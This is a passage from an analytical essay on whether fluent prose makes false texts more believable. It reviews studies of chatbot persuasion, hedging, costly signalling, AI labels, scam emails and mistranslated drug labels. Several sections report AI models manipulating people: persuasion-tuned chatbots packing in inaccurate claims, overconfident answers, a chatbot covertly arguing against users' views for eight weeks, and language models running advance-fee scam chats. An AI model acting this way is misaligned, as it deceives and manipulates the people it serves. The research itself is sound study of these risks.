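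GPT-4 wrote both the replies with facts and those without, presumably in equally good English. Fluent prose therefore changed people's minds much less without evidence. The test of length is less decisive, because Costello and colleagues chose groups just large enough to usually detect a halving of the effect, and a smaller loss from shorter replies could have gone undetected. The chatbot was also arguing for the truth, and real evidence may be more convincing than invented evidence.

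*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a chatbot was and whether it tailored its answers to the user's situation. Among people who got the same kind of chatbot, neither the length nor the readability of its answers predicted how far it persuaded them. This is a weak test of both, because tailoring added only 21 words and answers from a single chatbot probably don't differ much in readability.

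Length may matter most when readers have nothing else to judge an answer by. Most participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues didn't know the subjects of the exam questions, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. Someone defending a favourite conspiracy theory has usually read about it and can more easily tell whether a long reply contains anything new.

### More claims

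The strongest evidence for a rival explanation to fluency concerns the number of factual claims in a text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

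The researchers randomly told each model to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies that psychologists favour, including moral appeals, did worse than the simple instruction.

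They then counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims. Across the strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tried.

About 19 percent of the claims were inaccurate. The share was higher in the conditions that a statistical model picked out as the most persuasive:

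| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

This works out to about 0.9 false claims per conversation in the average condition and 6.6 in the most persuasive ones. A chatbot tuned to persuade would therefore expose people to roughly seven times as many falsehoods, even if its grammar did not improve.

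The falsehoods don't seem to have made the text persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

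*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later series of experiments, compared several recent models with human persuaders, including world-class competitive debaters. The models normally replied at once and averaged 294 words a message. In one condition, the researchers matched a model's message length and response time to the debaters', limiting it to about 55 words and making it wait about 92 seconds before replying. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the shift in opinion fell from about 14 points to a little under 10. The restricted model only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

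Readers were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with readers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with readers' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Several things could explain why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing, or readers might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

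The number of claims doesn't fully explain the results either. The restricted AI wrote less, replied more slowly and made fewer claims, so any of these three changes could explain the four points it lost. By the paper's figures, the coached debaters made only about four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made more than twice as many. They must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments.

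These experiments also measured support for policies. A person can come to favour a policy without believing any false claim about it, so a 14-point shift in opinion doesn't mean that 14 percent more people believed something untrue.

### Sounding sure

People normally say "I think" or "I'm not sure" to show how much others should rely on what they say. If a chatbot leaves out such phrases when it is guessing, readers may believe it more than they should, however well or badly it writes.

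In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a medical version of this test with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no questions and could look things up. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got half the questions wrong. For some participants, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

Participants who saw these first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent for those who saw none. They were also right more often, 72.8 percent of the time compared with 63.9 percent. Impersonal wording such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants without AI were right 74.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than any group that had its help.

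Hedges improved accuracy even though they appeared on right and wrong answers alike, probably because they made people check. Participants in the first-person group reported using their own internet search for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. A hedge raised the share of people who answered correctly from 43.6 to 52.0 percent when the AI was wrong, and lowered it only from 92.2 to 89.2 percent when the AI was right. Telling people plainly that an answer may be wrong apparently makes them think more carefully, whereas hard-to-read fonts don't seem to.

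When readers know nothing about the subject, small changes of wording can have far larger effects than any found in the research on spelling. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88 percent when it began "I'm sure it's".

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard geography question or look it up. Across four languages, participants relied about 65 percent of the time on answers that expressed strong certainty. People tend to rely even more on plain answers that don't mention certainty. Chatbots usually write this way unless asked to do otherwise, and raters may encourage it by preferring assertive answers. Participants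 also discounted hedges more in Japanese, where hedging is routine, than in English.

Hedges help most when they appear only on wrong answers, which requires the AI to detect its own mistakes. When *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) put hedges on exactly the AI's mistakes, people accepted 34 percent of those mistakes instead of 59 percent, and their acceptance of correct contributions hardly changed. The paper also tested a realistic case, in which the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went. About three in ten hedges then landed on correct contributions, and acceptance of those contributions fell from 87 to 49 percent. Acceptance of the hedged mistakes fell from 57 to 41 percent, but that drop could have been chance.

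Separate confidence labels seem to have less effect than wording within the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) marked chatbot answers as high or low confidence. Accuracy ratings averaged 3.77 with the high label and 3.62 with the low one, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. That is small, but whether the answer was correct made a difference of the same size.

It is less clear that emphatic language explains why AI persuades people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that quiz takers accepted a wrong answer 46 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35 percent when a paid human did, and suggests that Claude expressed more conviction. But in the 2026 debating experiments, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues found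 that adjusting for such words and for hedges did not reduce its advantage. Perhaps conviction matters more in a quiz, where readers only need to know which of two answers to pick, than in an argument about policy, where they have reasons to weigh.

Unlike a change in length or grammar, a hedge changes what a sentence asserts, so readers who believe a hedged claim less are responding sensibly to its content. A rewrite that corrects grammar but also drops a "may" therefore can't show the effect of fluency alone.

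### Whether fluency has a ceiling

Fluency may matter a great deal until a text is readable, and very little after that. The best evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. They had 24 language models, from tiny ones to the best of early 2024, write 720 short messages on ten American political issues, and tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 participants.

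An average-sized model shifted opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Larger models were more persuasive, but with steeply diminishing returns. The paper's estimate implies that a tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points. The two leading models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were not reliably more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, which was probably at least 40 times smaller.

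To find out why size helped, the researchers gave each message one point for mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar, one for staying on topic, and one for arguing for the right side. Models with average scores of 2 or less persuaded nobody, while persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the analysis controlled for this score, size no longer reliably predicted persuasion. Length, readability, and moral and emotional language did not predict it either. The leading models already had perfect scores.

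Only one of the three points is for fluency, so this result doesn't prove that fluency makes text more persuasive up to a ceiling. The smallest models may have failed because their messages argued for the wrong side or were about something else. Such messages won't persuade anyone of the right side, however good their grammar. The researchers scored all the messages on each point separately, so someone could check whether grammar still predicts persuasion among messages that stayed on topic and took the right side.

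The scoring was also coarse, because a message with a few typos could still get its point for grammar. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance or assign the scores at random, so they warn that the explanation "should be held lightly". The result fits the idea that text has to be readable to persuade, but it is weak evidence on whether five spelling mistakes in a readable text would matter.

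Models can become more persuasive even if their fluency has reached its ceiling. In the 2025 conversation experiments, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024 that was thought to be the same size. Both wrote fluent English, but the later version was trained differently after the initial phase, and its claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often.

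Fluent text can also have almost no effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a working chatbot to use in daily life. Whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot quietly argued against some voters' view of it. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

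Part of the gap is due to the 40 percent of people in the first group whose chatbot never mentioned the policy. If those people were unaffected, the effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. When the first group's chatbot did mention the policy, it did so only in passing and at most once per session, so it had little room for facts. The large effect may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

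### How much of the effect is due to fluency

How much fluency explains depends on which texts we compare. Two current chatbots both write clean prose, so fluency can explain almost none of the difference in how many people they mislead. The likelier reasons are how many claims each makes, how often those claims are false and whether it hedges.

Fluency could explain some of the difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot and a person, but the debating experiments suggest that it doesn't explain much. The AI held to human length and speed was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. People typing in a live chat usually make more mistakes than an AI does. If that was true of the debaters, and the two sides were otherwise evenly matched, cleaner writing accounted for at most about 1.6 of the AI's usual 14 points, or a little over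 a tenth. This estimate is rough, because the debaters may have argued better than the AI, which could have hidden a larger benefit from its cleaner prose.

When two texts differ only in a handful of mistakes, any difference in their effect on readers can be attributed to fluency. Estimates of that effect range from zero in the Slovak and Brazilian experiments to about half a standard deviation in the smaller of the British experiments on multiple sclerosis. Van Deemter's premise depends only on this comparison, so the rival explanations don't refute it. But they suggest that fluency is a minor reason why people believe false answers from chatbots. A chatbot that misspelled a few words but still made twenty claims per conversation without hedging would probably mislead most of the people that a polished one does.

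## Whether good writing is still evidence of truth

Readers may have good reason to believe fluent text more than clumsy text, because a writer who takes care over spelling may also take care over facts. Trusting good prose would then be a sensible habit that occasionally misleads them. Van Deemter's argument covers only the cases where it misleads them, because it starts from false texts, but readers have to decide how far to trust a text before they know whether it is true. The habit makes sense if fluent texts are true more often than clumsy ones, and programs that write clean prose with almost no effort from a person may have changed that.

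### When ease is a sign of truth

Reber and Unkelbach worked out when people are justified in treating ease of processing as a sign of truth. Reber and Unkelbach take their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who counts a belief as justified if it comes from a mental process that produces true beliefs often enough. They set the bar at better than chance, and they use Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of something in light of a piece of evidence:

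P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / ( P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false) )

The left side is the probability that a statement is true given that it is easy to process. P(true) is the share of statements that are true, and P(easy | true) is the share of true statements that are easy to process. P(false) and P(easy | false) are the corresponding shares for false statements.

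Their main case is repetition, so they consider only statements a person has met before. They assume that meeting a statement makes it easier to process by the same amount whether it is true or false. P(easy | true) and P(easy) are then equal and cancel in Bayes' theorem, which leaves P(true | easy) = P(true). A statement that is easy to process is therefore more likely to be true than false if most of the statements a person meets are true.

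They think this condition usually holds. People mostly say what they believe, and a check of cancer information on Wikipedia found errors in less than 2 percent of it. The height of the Great Pyramid also has only one true value and any number of false ones, so people should hear the true figure more often than any particular wrong one.

The result is weaker than it sounds because, once the terms cancel, ease no longer helps a person tell which of the statements they have met are true. If 90 percent of them are true, each has a 90 percent chance of being true, whether or not it is easy. In Reber and Unkelbach's example, a person calls 60 percent of these statements true, which is close to what students did in an earlier experiment. That person will be right 58 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), which beats chance, but someone who called every statement true would be right 90 percent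 of the time. Other people's honesty justifies the belief, and ease adds very little.

A reviewer of the paper raised a different problem by counting all possible statements, including those nobody has ever made. Suppose one in a thousand of these is true, and that a third of the true statements are easy to process, compared with one in a thousand of the false ones. An easy statement then has about a 25 percent chance of being true. That is 250 times the chance for a statement picked at random, so ease is very strong evidence of truth, but the statement is still probably false. Reber and Unkelbach answer that people only need to judge statements they actually meet. The example still applies to prose, because good writing could be strong evidence of truth where most texts are false, or no evidence where most are true.

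### Whether true statements are easier to read

Ease helps people tell truth from falsehood only if true statements are easier to process than false ones. *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) tested this in five experiments with 712 people. Participants rated statements they knew to be true as easier to read than statements they knew to be false, and correct sums as easier than incorrect ones. But when they did not know whether statements were true, they rated the true ones no easier to read than the false ones. So ease seems to depend on what readers already believe. This makes it little use for judging an unfamiliar claim about a medicine, where readers most need help.

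Computer analyses of real texts have produced mixed evidence on whether true texts are easier to read than false ones. In *On the Readability of Misinformation in Comparison to the Truth*, Tavakoli, Alani and Burel (2023) applied six readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length, to four collections of true and false items. In three collections, the false items were slightly harder to read. For example, sentences averaged 29 words in the false news articles and 25 in the true ones. But Tavakoli and colleagues also cite a study of more than 92,000 news articles in which the false ones were 3 percent easier to read.

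In the fourth collection, FEVEROUS, the true claims were harder to read than the false ones. Annotators wrote all the claims for research on fact-checking, and Tavakoli and colleagues discounted the result as artificial. But it may be the most relevant of the four for chatbots, because the same small group wrote both the true and the false claims, much as a single chatbot writes both right and wrong answers. In the other collections, different people presumably wrote the true and false items, so a difference in style could reflect a difference between honest and dishonest writers.

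Readability formulas also don't measure grammar or spelling. "Antibiotics works against influensa" scores about the same as the correctly written version, so none of these studies measures whether true texts contain fewer such errors.

### The same calculation for fluent writing

Nobody seems to have measured how often true and false texts are fluent, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose 70 of every 100 texts a reader sees are true, and 80 percent of the true texts and 40 percent of the false ones are fluent.

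| | Fluent | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| True texts (70) | 56 | 14 |
| False texts (30) | 12 | 18 |
| Chance that such a text is true | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Of the 68 fluent texts, 56 (82%) are true, so a reader who trusts a fluent text here will usually be right.

Now suppose that everyone who writes false texts uses a language model, and 80 percent of the false texts become fluent too. There are then 24 fluent false texts, and the chance that a fluent text is true falls to 56 out of 80, or 0.70. The chance that a clumsy text is true rises to 14 out of 20, also 0.70, so writing quality is no longer evidence of whether a text is true.

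Most fluent text is still true, so readers shouldn't disbelieve it, but they should trust it only as much as any other text from the same source. Readers who don't notice the change will keep giving fluent texts a 0.82 chance of being true, which is 12 percentage points too high, and will underestimate the chance that clumsy ones are true. If false texts became fluent even more often than true ones, say 95 percent of the time, the chance that a fluent text is true would drop to 0.66, and good writing would be weak evidence of falsehood.

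If a chatbot writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, the chance that a fluent answer is true is the chatbot's accuracy on that kind of question. A reader can learn that accuracy from a record of its past answers, but not from its prose.

### Why polish used to carry information

The economic theory of *costly signalling*, which Michael Spence introduced in 1973, explains why a sign like good writing is informative and how it can stop being so. A signal separates good candidates from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to send. For example, a degree can help an employer pick out able workers even if it teaches them nothing useful, provided that less able people find it much harder to get. If degrees became free and effortless, everyone would have one and employers would learn nothing from them.

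Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this with job applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely it was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to write a more tailored one and were also more likely to do the job well. With each extra point, a hired worker's chance of finishing with a five-star rating rose by about 1.7 percentage points.

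In April 2023 the site gave some workers a tool that writes proposals for them. By spring 2024, proposals from the tool scored 11.9 points on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. The score no longer predicted how the job would turn out, and the margin of error was small enough to rule out an effect half as large as the old one. Among proposals from the tool, those workers had spent longer on scored lower.

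Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

This is good evidence that easily produced writing can destroy a signal, but the signal was mostly how well a proposal was tailored to the job. Only one of the nine items in the score concerned clear and grammatical English. It was grouped with three other general items: relevant skills, experience and a professional tone. Before ChatGPT, employers did not reliably pay more for applicants who scored well on this group, probably because a worker can perfect one proposal and paste it into every application. These employers may therefore never have learned much from correct grammar.

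*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) describes another experiment, by Emma Wiles and others, on a writing aid that mostly corrected job applicants' spelling and grammar. Applicants who got the aid did better at finding work, and their employers were no less satisfied. If mistakes had been a reliable sign of a poor worker, hiding them should have left some employers disappointed. So employers may have been marking applicants down for mistakes that had little to do with the quality of their work.

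Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied scientific papers posted online before peer review and used software to guess which ones a language model had helped to write. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to end up in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without such help, but less likely if a model had helped. The reversal also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference.

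Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written prose often hides weak science. That may be right, but they measure quality by reviewers' opinions. If reviewers marked papers down for sounding like ChatGPT, the same reversal would appear even if the science was equally good. The study also used software to detect model use from abstracts, which will have missed authors who edited the model's text heavily. Researchers chose whether to use a model, so the two groups of papers may have differed in other ways.

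Complexity isn't the same as good writing, either. Before language models, more complex prose was associated with better papers, but in most of Tavakoli's collections it was associated with falsehood. What a style indicates depends on who tends to use it, which can differ between journals and newspapers.

### Whether readers have adjusted

Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted fairly quickly, but not completely. Before ChatGPT, three extra points on Galdin and Silbert's scale raised an applicant's chance of getting the job by 30 to 40 percent. The advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and fell to about 10 percent after the site introduced its own tool. A typical difference in proposal quality had helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $25.67, but by 2024 it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. Employers were still giving a lot of weight to proposal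 quality, even though it no longer predicted good work.

Cui and colleagues studied the same site with a different measure of tailoring. After the tool's launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 51 percent. Although employers couldn't see which applicants had used the tool, they relied a little more on workers' past reviews, which are harder to fake.

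The economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that under some conditions AI can make differences in skill more visible. Presumably this happens when the most skilled people also benefit most from it. But on Freelancer.com, workers who had previously written the most tailored letters gained 27 percent less from an AI writing tool than those who had written the least tailored ones.

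Employers are well placed to learn, because they pay for the work and find out whether it was good. Unkelbach's participants had similar feedback when they learned to distrust statements that were easy to read. Most readers get much less feedback and seem to adjust far less.

Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed more than 1,300 Americans everyday messages written by AI, such as an apology. Participants who were told that AI had written the message thought less of the sender, Molnar recounts in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*. Others were told nothing about the source, as in ordinary life. They rarely suspected AI, according to The Conversation (2026), so they didn't think less of the sender. Molnar told PsyPost, in *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, that academics may live in "a bubble"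 where suspicion of AI is routine. These participants were judging a sender's sincerity, though, and might be warier of a factual claim.

#### Labels

Telling readers that AI wrote a text makes them more suspicious, but usually of true and false text alike. Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022), in *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, showed 4,034 Americans real headlines, half true and half false, each tagged as written by a human or an AI reporter. The AI tag lowered accuracy ratings by 0.076 points on a four-point scale in the first experiment, where each person saw only one kind of tag, and by 0.145 points in the second, where each person saw both. (The paper reports these as 7.6 and 14.5 percentage points, but the averages in its tables are on the four-point scale.) Both effects are small, about 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations. In both experiments, the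 drop was about the same for true and false headlines.

So the label made readers more doubtful but no better at telling true text from false. By Bayes' theorem, a label that appears equally often on true and false text is no evidence either way. Readers would be right to discount labelled text only if AI-written news is less accurate than other news, which they can't learn from the label itself.

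The label's effect was larger when people saw both kinds of tag side by side, just as ease of reading matters more in mixed lists. Similarly, Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites work in which readers distrusted AI-written content only when they believed that some, but not all, of the content around them came from AI. If every text carried the label, the label might no longer make much difference.

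Not every study finds that disclosing AI use reduces trust. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Yang in which AI labels had no significant effect on how accurate people found misinformation or true content. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that readers trusted a research abstract more when they knew that a model had helped with it. Readers who weren't told whether a model had helped were often suspicious, even of abstracts that people had written alone. Perhaps scientists now assume that everyone uses a model and place more trust in those who admit it.

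#### Suspicious polish and honest typos

Some readers have begun to treat a certain kind of smooth writing as a bad sign. Dibia analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books, collected in early 2026. In 4.4 percent, the reviewer suspected AI had written the book. For books about generative AI the figure was 35.1 percent, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Some of these reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Reviewers who mentioned AI complained more than others about thin content and poor presentation, so they were probably not rejecting books for being well written.

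If polish suggests a machine, a mistake might suggest a person. Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, found in earlier research that people took typos as a sign that a writer was uneducated or didn't care, according to Hindi (2026). In May 2026 Ellison said that a typo may now signal "that you actually do care", because it means you wrote the message yourself, as Hindi (2026) reports in *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?*

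Hollandbeck (2026), in *Contrariwise*, describes people who put typos into their work on purpose to prove that a human wrote it. Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, reports that writers are changing their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation for fear of AI detectors. These changes are partly a response to software, so it isn't clear how many ordinary readers have become suspicious of good prose. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that many have, although people can engage with a post without believing it.

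None of these reports measures whether a typo makes readers more likely to believe a claim. A typo could easily help an apology, where readers care whether a person took the trouble to write it, but do nothing for a claim about antibiotics, where they care whether it is true. Typos also fail Spence's test, because they take no effort to add and a chatbot will include a few if asked. If readers started to reward typos, dishonest writers would be among the first to use them.

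### Showing readers the evidence instead

If prose no longer helps readers judge a text, information about its sources could. In their experiment with the made-up Chinese dynasty, Zhang and colleagues also tested a sidebar that shows how many of a text's claims have support, for example "5/5 claims verified", and lists sources such as *Nature Physics*. They call the measure behind it *provenance density*.

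Eighty-one people each read three short summaries, on silk, matcha and quantum computing. One summary had a "Made with AI" banner, one had the sidebar and one had neither. Participants rated each summary from 0 ("completely fabricated") to 10 ("completely factual").

| What readers saw | Fabricated texts | True texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
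| Evidence sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

With the sidebar, people could tell true from false very well, and the difference came to 1.8 standard deviations.

True texts scored higher on average with the banner (6.70) than without it (5.78). These averages don't support Zhang and colleagues' description of the banner as a blunt warning that makes people discount accurate text along with false text. The banner looks bad only when compared with the sidebar, which raised the average for true texts to 8.08.

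The experiment can't show much about the banner's effect, because the banner varied with the topic. The true text without a banner was about quantum computing, while the true texts with one were about silk and matcha. For the fabricated texts, the topics were reversed. No text appeared both with and without the banner, so the differences could come from the topics.

The sidebar's effect is easier to isolate, because some people read the true quantum text with the sidebar and others read it without, as with the matcha fabrication. Zhang and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so anyone could check whether the sidebar still has a large effect in those two comparisons.

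A bigger limitation is that the sidebar was always right. The researchers set its scores by hand, giving full marks to every true text and none to any fabrication, so participants who relied on it were in effect reading the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result an upper limit on what a working version could do.

They also built a working version and tested it on 200 answers from a language model, 41 of which another model judged to be false. Given one true and one false answer, its score would favour the true one about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Counting supporting sources did no better than guessing, since plenty of web pages support popular misconceptions. The most useful part asked the model the same question five times and checked whether the answers contradicted each other, which favoured the true answer about 60 percent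 of the time. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass that check. The whole process took 17 to 26 seconds per answer.

A sidebar that scores that poorly could do harm. In experiments by Danry and colleagues, people deferred to an AI system's verdicts on headlines whether the verdicts were right or wrong. If readers trust a sidebar the same way, a fabrication whose sidebar wrongly shows "5/5 claims verified" could be more believable than one with no sidebar.

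The study also had no clumsy texts. Adding a clumsy version of each fluent one would show whether a reliable sidebar makes readers ignore writing quality. If it does, clumsy and fluent fabrications should get the same low rating whenever the sidebar finds no support for them.

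## When clumsy falsehoods do more harm and clear ones less

A single false text that does more harm when badly written, or less when clear, would refute the strong reading of van Deemter's "can only". Scam emails are the best-known candidate, because many seem too crude to fool anyone, yet scammers keep sending them.

### Scam emails that put most people off

In the Nigerian scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and later asks for money to release it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why the senders don't at least pick a less notorious country. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34 percent named another West African country.

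Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that scammers profit from putting people off. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that takes labour. Someone who replies, becomes suspicious after two weeks and never pays is a loss. The scammer's expected profit is

(d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

Here N is the number of people who get the email, and d is the share of them who would pay if the scammer worked on them. G is the net gain from each payer, and C is the cost of corresponding with someone who never pays. The scammer corresponds with a share tp of the would-be payers and a share fp of everyone else. If 1 percent of people would pay, corresponding with everyone is profitable only when G is more than 99 times C. Herley guesses that d is one in 10,000 or lower for this scam, so the scammer has to keep fp very close to zero. An absurd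 story keeps fp low because sceptics delete the email, and the people who reply are mostly those who will go on believing.

To see how this affects the victims, suppose a scammer could send either of two emails to the same million people and makes $2,000 from each person who pays.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who would pay | 20 | 10 |
| Replies from people who would not | 980 | 40 |
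| Profit if each non-payer costs $50 | −$9,000 | $18,000 |
| Victims if the scammer has time for only 50 replies | 1 | 10 |

A scammer who answered everyone would find twice as many victims with the plausible email, but would lose money and presumably give up. A scammer with limited time would find ten times as many victims with the absurd email. In this example, the cruder falsehood does more harm only because the scammer's time is limited.

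Herley's explanation is a model, and he doesn't send out both kinds of email in the paper to compare them. Scammers may mention Nigeria simply because they copy each other's emails.

The larger problem for this counterexample is that the story, not the bad spelling, filters out sceptics. Herley even credits the senders with mastering a language that is foreign to most Nigerians. A prince could offer the same millions in perfect English and put off the same people. Bad spelling would work as a filter only if it put off sceptical people much more than credulous ones. In the experiment with the stomach-drug review, the readers who reacted to typos were those who generally trust other people, the opposite of what a scammer would need.

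Cheap language models also remove the reason for filtering. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argue in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that the labour of persuasion limits scams, and that a chatbot can supply it in hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten language models played a seller who gives away patio furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. Running both sides of all 1,200 cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation.

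The buyers were also language models, instructed to want the furniture, so the payment rate is weak evidence of how people would behave. The cost is more informative, though it leaves out setting up accounts and listings. If each non-payer in the example above cost 1.5 cents, the plausible email would make almost $40,000 and the absurd one almost $20,000. The absurd email is more profitable only when each non-payer costs more than about $21.

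Scammers who still need to filter their targets can do it without an absurd opening. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. These operations run romance scams, which take weeks or months of friendly messages. In the first few conversations, workers ask targets about their job, family and investment experience, and drop the unpromising ones.

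### Instructions that people misread

Garbled text can also harm readers who believe it but misunderstand it. Sharif and Tse (2010), in *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels*, examined labels from the translation software that Bronx pharmacies used. Half of the 76 labels had serious mistakes, according to Fox News' *drug label accuracy getting lost in translation*. Thirty-two were incompletely translated and six had major spelling or grammar errors. HealthDay's *Prescriptions Translated to Spanish Could Be Hazardous to Health* (2010) gives an English rendering of one label: "Take 1.2 aldia give dropperfuls with juice eleven to day."

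The "eleven" comes from the English word "once", which means eleven in Spanish. Sharif and Tse mention a documented case of a man who was supposed to take two blood pressure medicines once a day and took 11 pills of each. An untranslated word might have alerted the Israeli police officers, but this one looked like ordinary Spanish, so the man had no warning.

Someone defending van Deemter could object that bad writing made the doctor's correct instruction false, rather than making a false text more harmful. A fluent Spanish label would have been true, so the comparison changes both truth and fluency.

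That objection is fair, but a small change to the case answers it. Suppose the doctor wanted the man to take a pill every other day, and the pharmacy wrongly entered "once a day". A label in good Spanish would lead him to take twice the intended dose. If "once" were left in English, he might read it as the Spanish word for eleven and take 22 times the intended dose. Both labels come from the same false instruction, and the badly translated one is far more dangerous. This patient is hypothetical, but the misreading is documented, which is enough to refute the strong reading.

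It weakens the claim about averages much less. Garbling adds harm only when it produces a plausible reading that is worse than the original error, and most garbling doesn't. Other labels in the study had "dos besos" (two kisses) instead of "dos veces" (two times). A patient would probably guess the meaning or ask the pharmacist. *Pharmaceutical health care and Inuit language communications in Nunavut, Canada* mentions anecdotal cases of serious illness and death from wrongly translated labels, but a fluent mistranslation of a dose could cause those just as easily.

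Unclear wording causes misreading more often than broken grammar does. *Comprehensibility of a personalized medication overview compared to usual-care prescription drug labels* cites a 2006 study in which 37 percent of patients, including some with adequate health literacy, misunderstood the instructions on prescription labels. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* describes another study, in which 85 adults found most warning labels confusing. One recommendation was to replace "external" with "on your skin".

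Those labels were presumably accurate, so making them clearer would help patients take their medicine correctly. If a label gives the wrong dose, making it clearer helps patients take the wrong dose, including a few who might have misread it and taken the right amount by luck. So the research on labels supports writing true instructions clearly, but gives little reason to think that clear false ones are safer.

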